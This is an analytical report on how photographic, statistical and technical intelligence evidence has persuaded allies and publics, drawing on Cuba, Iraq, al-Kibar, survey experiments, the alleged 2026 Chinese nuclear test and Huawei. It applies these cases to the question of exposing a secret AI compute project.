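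Ordinary readers had even less evidence. An embassy employee in Paris had taped four of the prints to the floor and photographed them without a tripod, and newspapers printed rough reproductions of his enlargements. Kent doubts that even a leading analyst could have learned much from the results. He admits that nobody knows how many people felt they were being tricked, but he saw no political sign of them. He thinks most people looked at the poor copies and decided that their governments must have seen something better.

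Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, later confronted his Soviet counterpart with the photographs in front of the Security Council.

### Warheads and Turkey

The photographs did not show everything that made the missiles frightening. Kent told de Gaulle that the CIA could not positively identify a single nuclear warhead in Cuba, but thought some were very probably there because it could see suspicious storage areas under construction. One of Kennedy's briefing pictures, in Atomic Archive's *Briefing Photographs of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, has the caption "Nuclear Warhead Bunker Under Construction", but it shows only a building site, and the word "warhead" came from the analysts. Kent also remarks that recognising the longer-range missile site and the cruise missiles took "a lot more faith than simple good eyesight", though French intelligence officers accepted both without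 question.

Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of Britain's opposition, shows that someone can accept the photographs and still resist the conclusion drawn from them. He had suspected Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons. When Cooper showed him the photographs on Tuesday evening, he was visibly shaken and admitted that he had been wrong. But he then asked why Soviet missiles near Florida were any worse than the American nuclear missiles in Turkey, close to the Soviet Union. He dismissed most of the usual answers, but was impressed by the argument that missiles from Cuba would come from outside the area covered by America's early-warning radar, which did change the balance between the two sides. His deputy, George Brown, asked how many missiles each side had and whether the Soviet Union would get any warning of a launch from Turkey.

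A sharper photograph would not have helped with any of these questions. Gaitskell accepted that the Soviet missiles existed and what they were for, but asked what entitled the Americans to object to them. Governments with their own large AI projects could expect the same challenge. Kennedy evidently thought the comparison had some force. Holland recounts that Kennedy secretly agreed to dismantle the missiles in Turkey in return for the Soviet withdrawal, and that his administration hid the bargain so well that it remained an unconfirmed rumour for nearly three decades.

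### Iraq, 2003

On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, tried to convince the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He warned that his satellite photographs were "hard for the average person to interpret, hard for me" (Powell 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*).

One pair of pictures showed 15 ammunition bunkers at Taji, four of which Powell said held chemical munitions. He cited two "sure signs", a small security building and a truck that he described as a decontamination vehicle in case of leaks. The second picture, from 22 December, showed UN inspectors arriving and the vehicles gone from two of the bunkers. Powell inferred that Iraq had cleaned up after a tip-off. Other pictures showed lorries at missile and biological sites shortly before inspections resumed in November. He said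 the Americans had seen this "house cleaning" at close to 30 sites, though "we don't know precisely what Iraq was moving".

Powell said Iraq had at least seven factories for making biological weapons, mounted on lorries and railway wagons, and called them one of the most worrisome discoveries. He had no photographs of them and showed drawings instead. According to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003), the drawings were based on first-hand descriptions, mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one of the factories. Powell said other sources had corroborated the engineer's account.

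Nine days later, Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council that the movements in one pair of Powell's pictures could just as easily have been routine. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no mobile factories. The engineer later admitted he had made up his story.

The bunkers and lorries in Powell's photographs were real, and only the interpretation was wrong. A lorry beside a bunker might be there to remove nerve gas or to do some ordinary job, and the photographs could not show which. Showing more of them helped less than it seemed to. Suppose, for illustration, that a convoy was 1.5 times as likely to appear at a site if Iraq was hiding weapons as if it was not. One picture of a convoy would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should hardly change anyone's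 mind. Thirty independent pictures would have a combined ratio of nearly 200,000, which would convince almost anybody. But Powell's sites were not independent, because he explained all the convoys by the same supposed plan to hide weapons. If Iraq was tidying up for some other reason before the inspectors came, that would also explain all of them.

Several American politicians found Powell's presentation convincing. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's foreign relations committee, called the case "powerful and I think irrefutable", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Powell calls Iraqi breach 'undeniable'*. Public opinion shifted less. Most Americans already favoured an invasion, and support rose by about five points in Gallup's polls just after the speech. Nobody can say how much of that rise came from the pictures, since Powell also played intercepted conversations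 and was widely trusted.

Other governments mostly kept their positions. France proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors, and Russia said that only the inspectors could decide how much time they needed. RFE/RL (2003) reported that France, Russia and China still wanted a political settlement. The Council did not simply dismiss the presentation, though, since several members suspected Iraq of concealing weapons.

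A reaction from the day of Powell's speech explains governments' resistance to war better than the quality of his images does. Cirincione (2003), in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, argued that Powell had concentrated on Iraq's deceptions, while most countries wanted evidence of a danger urgent or severe enough to justify an invasion and heard nothing new about it. Even the deception claim turned out to be badly overstated, but governments could resist the call for war without knowing that.

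### Syria, 2008

Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, on 6 September 2007. American officials waited more than seven months to say publicly that it had been a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. They feared that an earlier announcement would push Syria to retaliate.

Syria's covert reactor resembles a hidden data centre more closely than the Cuban case does, because its exterior revealed so little about its purpose. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official admitted that it was hard to tell from satellite pictures what the building was for. It had no visible cooling system, no massive ventilation and no large electricity supply, and Syria had added thin outer walls and a false roof to disguise its shape. American intelligence had suspected nuclear cooperation between Syria and North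 Korea since 2003 and had found the building in satellite pictures by about 2006, but could not identify it.

In spring 2007, the CIA obtained dozens of ground-level photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. They showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and the pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, which looked much like those at North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. The officials would not say who had taken the pictures, but they explained how analysts had traced a duct from an interior photograph to a window and then found the same window and duct in satellite pictures. This gave the audience a way to connect the anonymous photographs with the real site, which the British newspapers in 1962 had lacked.

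The officials then argued by elimination. No power lines ran from the building, so it was not there to make electricity. It was less suitable for research than facilities Syria already had. That left plutonium, and they could think of no reason for Syria to want plutonium other than a weapon. They gave a separate level of confidence for each conclusion:

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
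| North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for a decade | High |
| North Koreans had helped build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher afterwards |
| The plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low |

The officials also believed the last conclusion, but they called their confidence in it "low" because they had little direct evidence and were relying mainly on judgement. A weapons programme would need a reprocessing plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel, and they had found none in the area. They also could not say where Syria would have got its uranium. A journalist told them that the lack of a reprocessing plant was the hardest part of their evidence to accept, and one official agreed that the project made no sense without one.

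The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was firmer, citing "good reason to believe" that the reactor "was not intended for peaceful purposes". People who heard only that version would not have known how much weaker the evidence was for the reactor's purpose than for the reactor itself.

Specialists were easier to convince once they had seen photographs of the building's interior. In 2007, when only satellite pictures were public, some thought the building could be a reactor, but others were sceptical. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, the doubters included Cirincione and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the blog Arms Control Wonk, responded to news of the interior photographs with "Well, finally, some evidence" in *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008).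 He then compared them with pictures of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor. In *Just How Big Was Al Kibar Again?* (2008), he accepted that the building was a reactor but suspected it was quite a bit smaller than Yongbyon, whereas the officials had called the two similar in size. VOA reported that ElBaradei promised to investigate whether the American information was true. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

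### Pictures and what they prove

Specialists saw photographs of al-Kibar in both 2007 and 2008, but the 2008 ones persuaded them more. The earlier photographs showed a plain building that could have had many uses, while the later ones showed a grid of fuel tubes, which is hard to explain as anything but part of a reactor. The specialists' reaction fits the view that evidence persuades less when it proves less, and it is hard to explain by visibility alone, since they saw photographs both times. Syria's demolition of the ruins between the two releases may also have made them more suspicious.

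The British newspapers of October 1962 are better evidence that pictures themselves persuade. Readers could make out very little in the printed copies, so the details probably did not convince them. Perhaps a picture makes a claim feel more real even when nobody can interpret it. Or perhaps readers were reassured that the US government had committed itself to evidence that British analysts could examine and the Soviet government could dispute. Historians cannot separate these explanations using the surviving record, but researchers might be able to by showing some people a picture and others only the words.

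Whether a picture persuaded specialists and allied governments depended mostly on whom they trusted and what they were being asked to support. De Gaulle accepted that there were missiles in Cuba before he saw a photograph. Forty years later, the French government saw Powell's photographs of Iraq and still wanted more inspectors. Kennedy was asking allies to support a naval blockade, while Powell was preparing them for an invasion, so Powell needed stronger proof even for people who trusted both men equally.

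A government exposing a secret AI project could not count on photographs as revealing as those from al-Kibar, because rows of identical servers have no equivalent of the fuel tubes that showed what the Syrian building was. Innocent uses would also be difficult to rule out. Officials in 2008 could point to missing power lines, but a data centre needs power lines whatever it is doing. The nearest equivalent might be a huge site with no network connection to customers, but satellites can rarely see buried cables.

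## Do experiments show that pictures persuade more than numbers?

Nobody can now tell whether the Cuban photographs themselves changed British newspapers' positions in 1962, but an experiment can separate a picture's effect from the effect of everything presented with it. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, give each group a slightly different version of the same story, and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the story caused the difference.

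Researchers have run such experiments with satellite imagery, bare accusations, leaked documents and photographs of nuts, but none tested evidence about AI compute. On the whole, the experiments suggest that a picture makes a claim only slightly more believable and that people's opinion of the accuser matters more.

### Satellite imagery from private companies

The closest experiments are about commercial satellites. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, tested how public support for leaders and their foreign policies changes when someone outside government publishes satellite imagery. They found that the imagery could shift opinion and that, depending on its content, it either strengthened or weakened the effect of similar information from the government.

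The pictures themselves may not explain this result, because commercial imagery also adds a source that does not work for the government. The audience might have reacted just as strongly to a written statement from the same company. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos explain their result in roughly these terms, describing private satellite owners as alternative sources who can check what officials claim. To show that the picture itself persuaded people, an experimenter would have to keep the source the same and change only what people saw.

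Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* gives a real example. Researchers outside government used commercial satellite pictures to find more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China, and US Strategic Command then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. Washington gained independent evidence without exposing its own satellites. Epoch AI could similarly support an accusation about a data centre, but it would be looking at the same cooling fans as the government. Its support would make claims about the hardware more credible but add little evidence of what the hardware was for.

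### An accusation with no evidence

Chaudoin and Lim (2025), in *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, tested the accuser's word by itself. In October 2024 they surveyed 6,742 people in Turkey, India, Indonesia and South Africa, about 1,700 in each country. The four governments had neither joined the sanctions against Russia nor firmly sided with it.

All participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. The control group read nothing else. A second group read one more sentence, which said that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and a third group read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC). Nobody saw photographs, documents or numbers as evidence. Before reading, participants had estimated the chance that Russia had broken the laws of war in the previous five years and rated how much they trusted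 the United States and the ICC.

On average, people who read the American accusation thought Russian guilt slightly less likely than the control group did. The ICC's accusation made almost no difference on average because it raised some people's belief in Russian guilt and lowered others'. The table divides participants by whether they were above or below their country's median on each of the two earlier questions, and shows how far each accusation changed belief in Russian guilt on a 100-point scale.

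| Earlier view of Russian guilt | Earlier trust in the accuser | ICC accusation | US accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less convinced | Higher | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Less convinced | Lower | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| More convinced | Higher | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| More convinced | Lower | −3.0 | −4.4 |

These changes are small, and only the two larger falls after the American accusation are statistically significant on their own. But the gap between the ICC's +2.8 and −3.0 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

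Chaudoin and Lim predicted this pattern from a simple model. Each person remembers an accuser as having been right α times and wrong β times, and updates as follows:

odds of guilt afterwards = odds of guilt beforehand × α/β

An accuser's word is evidence with its own likelihood ratio, α/β. If an ally thinks Washington is right three times out of four, the ratio is 3, the same as for the invented data-centre slide. If the ally thinks Washington is right half the time, the ratio is 1 and the accusation should not change the ally's belief. If the ally thinks Washington is right only one time in four, the ratio is a third, and an ally who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should now think it 25 per cent likely. On the model's assumptions, people who trust an accuser this little are reasoning correctly when an accusation makes them believe the claim less.

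A ratio below 1 requires a lot of distrust, though. A government that accuses its rivals regardless of their guilt has a ratio of 1, so its accusations should have no effect. The ratio drops below 1 only if the government is more likely to accuse an innocent rival than a guilty one. Perhaps some participants did think this of the United States, but others may have been annoyed to hear it lecturing another country.

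The "higher trust" group did not necessarily have much trust in the source. In Turkey, average trust in the United States was 36 out of 100, compared with 55 for the ICC, so a participant could be above the median and still trust the United States very little. In India, the averages were 68 for the United States and 73 for the ICC. Turkish audiences would therefore start out much less trusting of an American slide about a hidden data centre than Indian audiences would.

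Among people who trusted the ICC but were less convinced of Russia's guilt, the court's accusation raised support for aid to Ukraine more than it raised belief in that guilt. Support for both military and non-military aid rose by 0.22 on a five-point scale, or about 5 per cent of the scale's length, while belief in Russian guilt rose by less than 3 per cent of its own scale. Support for sanctions rose by 0.14, which could be due to chance. The survey did not measure alarm, so it is unclear whether people backed aid because they were more worried or because a court had made aid seem more legitimate.

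Accusing Russia also lowered trust in the United States by about 1.5 points out of 100, which would make the next US accusation slightly less persuasive.

By October 2024, participants could have followed the war for more than two years, so one sentence could have told them little. A secret AI project would be news to nearly everyone, so an accusation might change people's views more, in either direction. The accusation would also come with some evidence, and the experiment cannot show how much evidence a distrusted accuser would need to persuade people.

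### Changing only the presentation

Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Is a Picture Worth 280 Characters*, changed only the appearance of a report and kept its source and wording the same. In June 2023 they told 1,511 American adults about a leaked US intelligence report that Russia had supplied Syria with chemical weapons. Some participants saw a realistic image of the report's first page, with an official seal and serial number. The rest read the same words as plain text.

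The image had no clear effect on whether people thought Russia had supplied the weapons, but it made them less likely to think the report was genuine. This surprised Harris and Lin-Greenberg, so they tried again with 1,206 new participants. The study's appendix, *Survey Implementation and Survey Instruments*, shows that this version accused North Korea instead of Russia, but the image again made people more suspicious of the document. The researchers suspect that it looked wrong because they had left out the secrecy markings, which federal rules restrict. People had been similarly suspicious of the CIA's photographs of Cuba when the place names were missing.

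Another of their experiments shows that numbers can matter a great deal. In November 2023, 1,793 Americans read about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. In one version, both a conventional attack and a nuclear attack had a 90 per cent chance of success. In the other, the conventional attack's chance was 45 per cent. Approval for using nuclear weapons was sharply higher in the second version. Formatting the story as a newspaper article instead of plain text made no difference.

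The participants had no reason to doubt the percentages, which came from the country's top military officer in an undisputed story. The headline also told them that the nuclear option was dramatically better. In a real accusation, the accused government would dispute the power estimate and offer an innocent explanation for the site. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that people can't respond to a danger expressed in figures. The participants responded strongly when they could see what the figures meant for the decision in front of them, but it is hard to see what "130 megawatts" means for a decision.

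*Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity* (Kreps and Roblin, 2019) tested whether presentation affected support for attacking a state that was developing nuclear weapons. About 1,400 people recruited online supported the conflict about equally whether they read a mock news story or a short plain text.

All the images in these experiments were pictures of text, so unlike a photograph of a missile, they contained no more evidence than the plain versions. The experiments do show that a government would probably gain little by designing a more impressive slide.

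### Photographs that prove nothing

Psychologists have tested real photographs, mostly with trivia. In the best-known experiments, Newman, Garry and colleagues asked people to judge claims such as "this celebrity is alive" (*Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, 2012). Some claims came with a photograph of the subject that gave no evidence either way. For unfamiliar celebrities, people were more likely to say "true" when they saw a photograph, whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. The Jury Expert's *The Truthiness of Visual Evidence* (2013) reports that the effect lasted for up to two days in a later study.

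Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) say the best-supported explanation is that a photograph makes a claim easier to process, and people mistake this ease for truth. If so, a picture of a long grey building could make "this site holds 100,000 chips" seem truer without providing any evidence about chips. But Newman and colleagues found that a few words of equally uninformative description worked about as well as a photograph, so a vivid sentence about the building might have the same effect.

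The effect is also small. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020) cites an average of d = 0.23, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. At that size, the average rating with a photograph would be higher than about 59 per cent of the ratings without one, compared with 50 per cent if photographs had no effect. The paper cites a larger effect of source credibility on people's attitudes, with a d of 0.35 to 0.42, which corresponds to about 64 to 66 per cent on the same measure.

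Two other findings they cite make the photo effect less useful to an accuser. The effect appears only when the same people judge some claims with photographs and others without, but a public reacting to a disclosure might see only one accusation. In one study, photographs also raised belief in positive claims but not in negative ones, and an accusation against another government is a negative claim.

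Nadarevic and colleagues then tested pictures and sources together. In their first experiment, 87 students at the University of Oslo rated 60 statements about subjects such as health and politics, with or without a related picture. Each statement came from an expert institution, a layperson with an irrelevant job, or no named source. In this experiment and two others, pictures had no detectable effect on how true people thought the statements were, while the source's credibility had a strong effect. The researchers had planned for samples of at least 60 people, enough to detect a moderate effect reliably, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.23, which is about half that size.

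In an early study, people thought the reasoning in neuroscience articles made more sense when the articles included a brain image. A large replication found little or no effect.

Repetition increases belief more than photographs do, with an average effect of about d = 0.5. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements*, note that earlier researchers found this effect even for highly implausible claims, and after delays of up to a month. If officials repeated "100,000 secret chips" every day for a month, many people would probably believe it more, even though the evidence had not changed.

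These experiments may overstate how persuasive photographs are now, because people in 2012 had less reason to suspect that a picture was fake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* warns that a tool for generating satellite images makes it easier for anyone to dismiss a real one as fake.

### Video, statistics and stories

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) gave more than 7,600 Americans persuasive political messages as either videos or written transcripts. People who watched a video were more likely to believe that an event had occurred than people who read the transcript, but video had a much smaller advantage in changing their attitudes or what they intended to do.

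This suggests that footage in a weapons accusation mainly helps persuade people that the hardware exists. In an AI case, the accuser's evidence is already strongest on that claim. Footage of a data centre might settle whether the building was there without making people more supportive of sanctions.

Psychologists have also compared statistics with stories about individuals, mostly in research on health. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) pooled earlier experiments and found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. A later meta-analysis, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found that stories persuaded more than statistics when people were emotionally involved, for example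 because a threat was severe.

If the same holds for intelligence, a power estimate could convince people that a site exists without making them want to act. An account from an engineer who worked there might motivate them more, and would also be better evidence of what the chips were doing. But patients deciding whether to have a medical test are in a very different position from voters deciding whether to confront a foreign government.

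### An experiment on AI compute

A direct test would tell people that an unnamed country had secretly built something it had promised not to build, and that it could threaten its neighbours within a year. Each participant would see one version of the accusation and one kind of evidence:

| Alleged secret | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Missiles | None |
| Missiles | A photograph of a missile on its launcher |
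| Missiles | The number of missiles, with no picture |
| AI project | None |
| AI project | A photograph of a data centre |
| AI project | "About 130 megawatts" |
| AI project | "About 100,000 AI chips" |

The missile count matters because a missile photograph differs from a power figure both in being a picture and in showing a more familiar danger. If people found the missile count as convincing as the missile photograph, but were unmoved by both the data-centre photograph and the power figure, the AI evidence would be failing to persuade because of its subject or what it proved, and visibility would have little to do with it.

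Each version would come from the US government, the United Nations or an independent research institute using commercial satellites. The researchers might need to explain what commercial satellites are, since McAmis, Sim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 99 Americans and found that most did not know about them. They would measure participants' trust in each source beforehand, and run the experiment both in allied countries and in countries like the four that Chaudoin and Lim chose.

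Afterwards, participants would give a probability for each of the four claims, from whether the hardware exists to whether the result is dangerous. They would also say how worried they were and whether they would support inspections, sanctions or an attack. Asking only "do you believe it?" would not identify people who accept that the data centre exists but see nothing wrong with it.

This still would not show whether the power figure persuades less because of its form or because it really is weaker proof. So half of the participants would also learn how reliable the evidence was. They might read that analysts had found evidence like this in 90 per cent of past cases where the accusation was true, and in 30 per cent of cases where it was false. The wording would be the same for photographs and figures, so both would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and should change people's odds equally. If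 people who saw a photograph were still more convinced than people who saw a figure, they would be responding to the form of the evidence. If the gap disappeared, people had probably been discounting the figure because they thought it proved less.

Half of the participants could also read a denial from the accused country. Big Think describes an experiment in which people who had earlier caught their government falsely denying a rumour were much less likely to believe its next denial. An accused state's record of exposed lies might therefore help its accuser.

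The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two kinds of evidence, researchers would need about 390 people for each kind, or roughly 2,750 in total. Testing whether a photograph helps a distrusted accuser more than a trusted one would take more people, because it means comparing two differences. If those two differences were themselves 0.2 apart, the experiment would need about 780 people for each of the 21 combinations of evidence and source, or around 16,500 in total, which is more than twice as many as Chaudoin and Lim surveyed.

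Any effects found in an experiment would probably be larger than in real life. *Bringing the Public Back In* argues that foreign-policy survey experiments exaggerate effects because participants get their information in an unrealistic setting. Outside the survey, people would hear the accusation alongside competing stories, and many would never see the evidence. Allied officials could ask Washington for its classified files. Harris and Lin-Greenberg suggest testing whether elites react to realistic graphics differently from the public. Legislators and sanctions officials would be the obvious participants, but few experiments could recruit enough of them to detect a small effect.

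## How have allies and publics received technical evidence that no one could photograph?

Foreign officials seldom take part in survey experiments, but they have had to respond to several real accusations that no photograph could settle. In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, citing a faint tremor. Between 2018 and 2020, it warned allies that the Chinese company Huawei could spy on their mobile networks. In 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures. Nearly two years earlier, a private company had traced a long series of hacks to the Chinese army. Evidence about a training run would be similar, since most people could not interpret the measurements themselves.

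### A tremor near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies", Michigan Public (2026) reported.

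DiNanno gave the date of the alleged test but no supporting data. Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as seeing "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He ruled out an earthquake and mining. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he would not tell NPR whether the United States had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

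Outsiders could check this claim unusually well because the station belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), an international body in Vienna with 307 monitoring facilities worldwide. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said on the day of DiNanno's speech that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. On the day of Yeaw's talk, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that, so Floyd said it was impossible to assess their cause with confidence.

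Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, says it is unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only in its second statement, and suggests that the organisation may have been in touch with Washington. The two statements are compatible, since instruments can record a tremor that does not look like a nuclear test. But many people must have taken the first statement to mean that the instruments had recorded nothing.

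Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by its waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found strong compressional waves in the signal, as an explosion would produce. But an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, so NORSAR could not "confirm or refute" the American claim.

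Earthquakes do happen near the test site. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event there looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of China's old nuclear tests. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion, so this event shook the ground roughly a hundred times as hard as the one in 2020, which gave the experts much more to compare.

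With so little data, specialists could not even agree on how many events there had been or where. The table includes an August 2026 assessment, *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, by SWP, a think tank that advises the German government and parliament.

| Source | Events | Location | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeaw | One explosion | Lop Nur test site | Nuclear test |
| CTBTO | Two very small events | Two points about 60 km apart | Unknown |
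| NORSAR | One small signal | Lop Nur region, but hard to pin down | Explosion or earthquake |
| SWP | Two explosions | Beneath the test site | Probably nuclear, but not proven |

The 60 kilometres comes from the coordinates that the CTBTO published. Osugi puts both points more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

### From ten tons to four hundred

The estimated size of the alleged test depends heavily on whether China muffled it. Osugi reports that NORSAR put it at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, assuming it was an explosion and was not muffled. The most effective muffling, or decoupling, on record was in a salt dome and made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. In harder rock, the US National Academies expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in a 2012 report. Liang notes that China's known tests at Lop Nur were in granite or other rock. With a factor of 20 to 40, the true size of a muffled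 test would be 60 to 600 tonnes.

SWP uses a calculation like this to argue that the explosion was nuclear. It multiplies an American estimate of 10 tons by 20 to 40 and gets 200 to 400 tons, more than the chemical explosions that scientists set off in permitted weapons experiments. But the argument is close to circular. The higher figure applies only if China fired the device in a cavity, and the main reason to think it dug one is the suspicion that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, 10 tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to explain the American estimate. The United States set off 16 tons of ordinary explosive underground in Nevada that September, in an experiment to mimic the alleged test, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

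SWP has one separate reason to believe in the cavity. Its collapse after an explosion could have caused the second tremor. Both tremors would then have to come from the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for them are 60 kilometres apart. A location based on one station could easily be wrong by that much, so the coordinates neither support a collapse nor rule one out.

Waves alone also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Radioactive particles or gas from the site could, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any.

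There were sharp satellite pictures in this case too, but they did not help either side because the disputed event was underground. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change and called the result inconclusive, because the test could have happened elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Other pictures show years of new roads, tunnels and storage buildings at Lop Nur, but SWP points out that similar work is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

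### Who believed it?

PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published on 17 February by a Polish government-funded institute, noted that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. No allied government seems to have publicly endorsed it since. Experts disagreed about the claim. Osugi, at a Japanese institute, could not see why Washington was so confident. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, took the claim seriously because it fitted the recent activity at Lop Nur and might be based on secret intelligence.

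Non-specialists tended to overstate how decisive the evidence was. Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, wrote that the CTBTO had "publicly rejected the claim", but Floyd had said only that the network had detected nothing consistent with a test. SWP described the organisation's two "very small seismic events" as two clearly distinguishable explosions. An accuser presenting a chip estimate should expect both supporters and opponents to overstate the evidence in the same way.

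SWP's advice was more careful than its seismology. It judged the evidence inconclusive but said Germany should seriously consider the possibility of a Chinese violation, partly because Beijing had offered no convincing alternative explanation. That is a sensible way to treat evidence that only modestly favours one explanation over another. But a government has no obvious way to announce that it now thinks an accusation 40 per cent likely to be true, up from 20 per cent, and if it says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed its view.

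Allies also had a reason to keep quiet even if they were convinced, because publicly agreeing with DiNanno would have helped justify a return to American nuclear testing, which they probably opposed. Immediately before making his accusation, DiNanno mentioned President Trump's October 2025 statement that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. China said that Washington was inventing a pretext, and Responsible Statecraft's *Is China really testing nuclear weapons?* similarly describes the administration as apparently using the claims to push for American tests. SWP argues that a general return to testing would help China and Russia more than the United States.

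Australia, by contrast, quickly joined the United States in voicing alarm about China's nuclear programme on 6 July 2026, after China fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific (*China missile test raises nuclear proliferation concerns*, The Straits Times, 2026). This only weakly supports the idea that allies react more readily to weapons they can see, because nobody had to prove that the launch had happened, and Australia's objection did not help anyone justify nuclear tests.

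The accusation may have had more effect on China than on America's allies. By October, American and Chinese officials had informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, and one source told CNN that the Chinese raised the idea first. No one has shown that the accusation led to these talks, and former officials suspected that Beijing only wanted goodwill before a summit. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, thinks that releasing the intelligence also showed Beijing what the United States can detect.

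A formal inspection could have done much more to settle the matter. The treaty allows such inspections only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

### Huawei and 5G

The United States warned from 2018 that Chinese law could force Huawei to help Chinese spies, and that a company supplying 5G mobile networks could eavesdrop on them or shut them down. The US government published no example of Huawei misusing a 5G network. In February 2020, American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that Huawei could secretly get into networks through the access points built for police wiretaps, and that they had shared the details with Britain and Germany. They released no proof, and Huawei denied the claim.

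Britain was better placed than most allies to judge Huawei's equipment. Since 2010, security-cleared experts at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury had examined the company's equipment and code, and from 2014 a board led by British cyber-security officials oversaw their work. The board's 2019 report described serious engineering flaws, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The examiners also had trouble confirming that the code they saw matched the code running in British networks. In January 2020, the government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network and limited it to 35 per cent of the rest.

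Australia had already banned Huawei from 5G in August 2018. Its signals intelligence agency argued that 5G blurs the line between the sensitive core of a network and its edge, so keeping a supplier out of the core would not contain the risk. British officials thought they could still separate the two. Both countries have expert staff and are close intelligence partners, so ignorance on either side cannot explain their disagreement.

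Arne Schönbohm, who ran Germany's federal cyber-security agency, told *Der Spiegel* in December 2018 that a decision as serious as banning Huawei required evidence, and that his agency had none. A few months later, the American ambassador warned that Washington might share less intelligence with Germany if it let Huawei into its 5G networks. In January 2020, *Handelsblatt* reported that, according to a confidential foreign ministry note, the United States had supplied proof that Huawei worked with Chinese security services. Germany still did not ban the company that year. German operators relied heavily on its equipment, and the Chinese ambassador had hinted at consequences for German carmakers. In 2024, the government and operators agreed to remove Chinese components from the core of the operators' 5G networks by the end of 2026.

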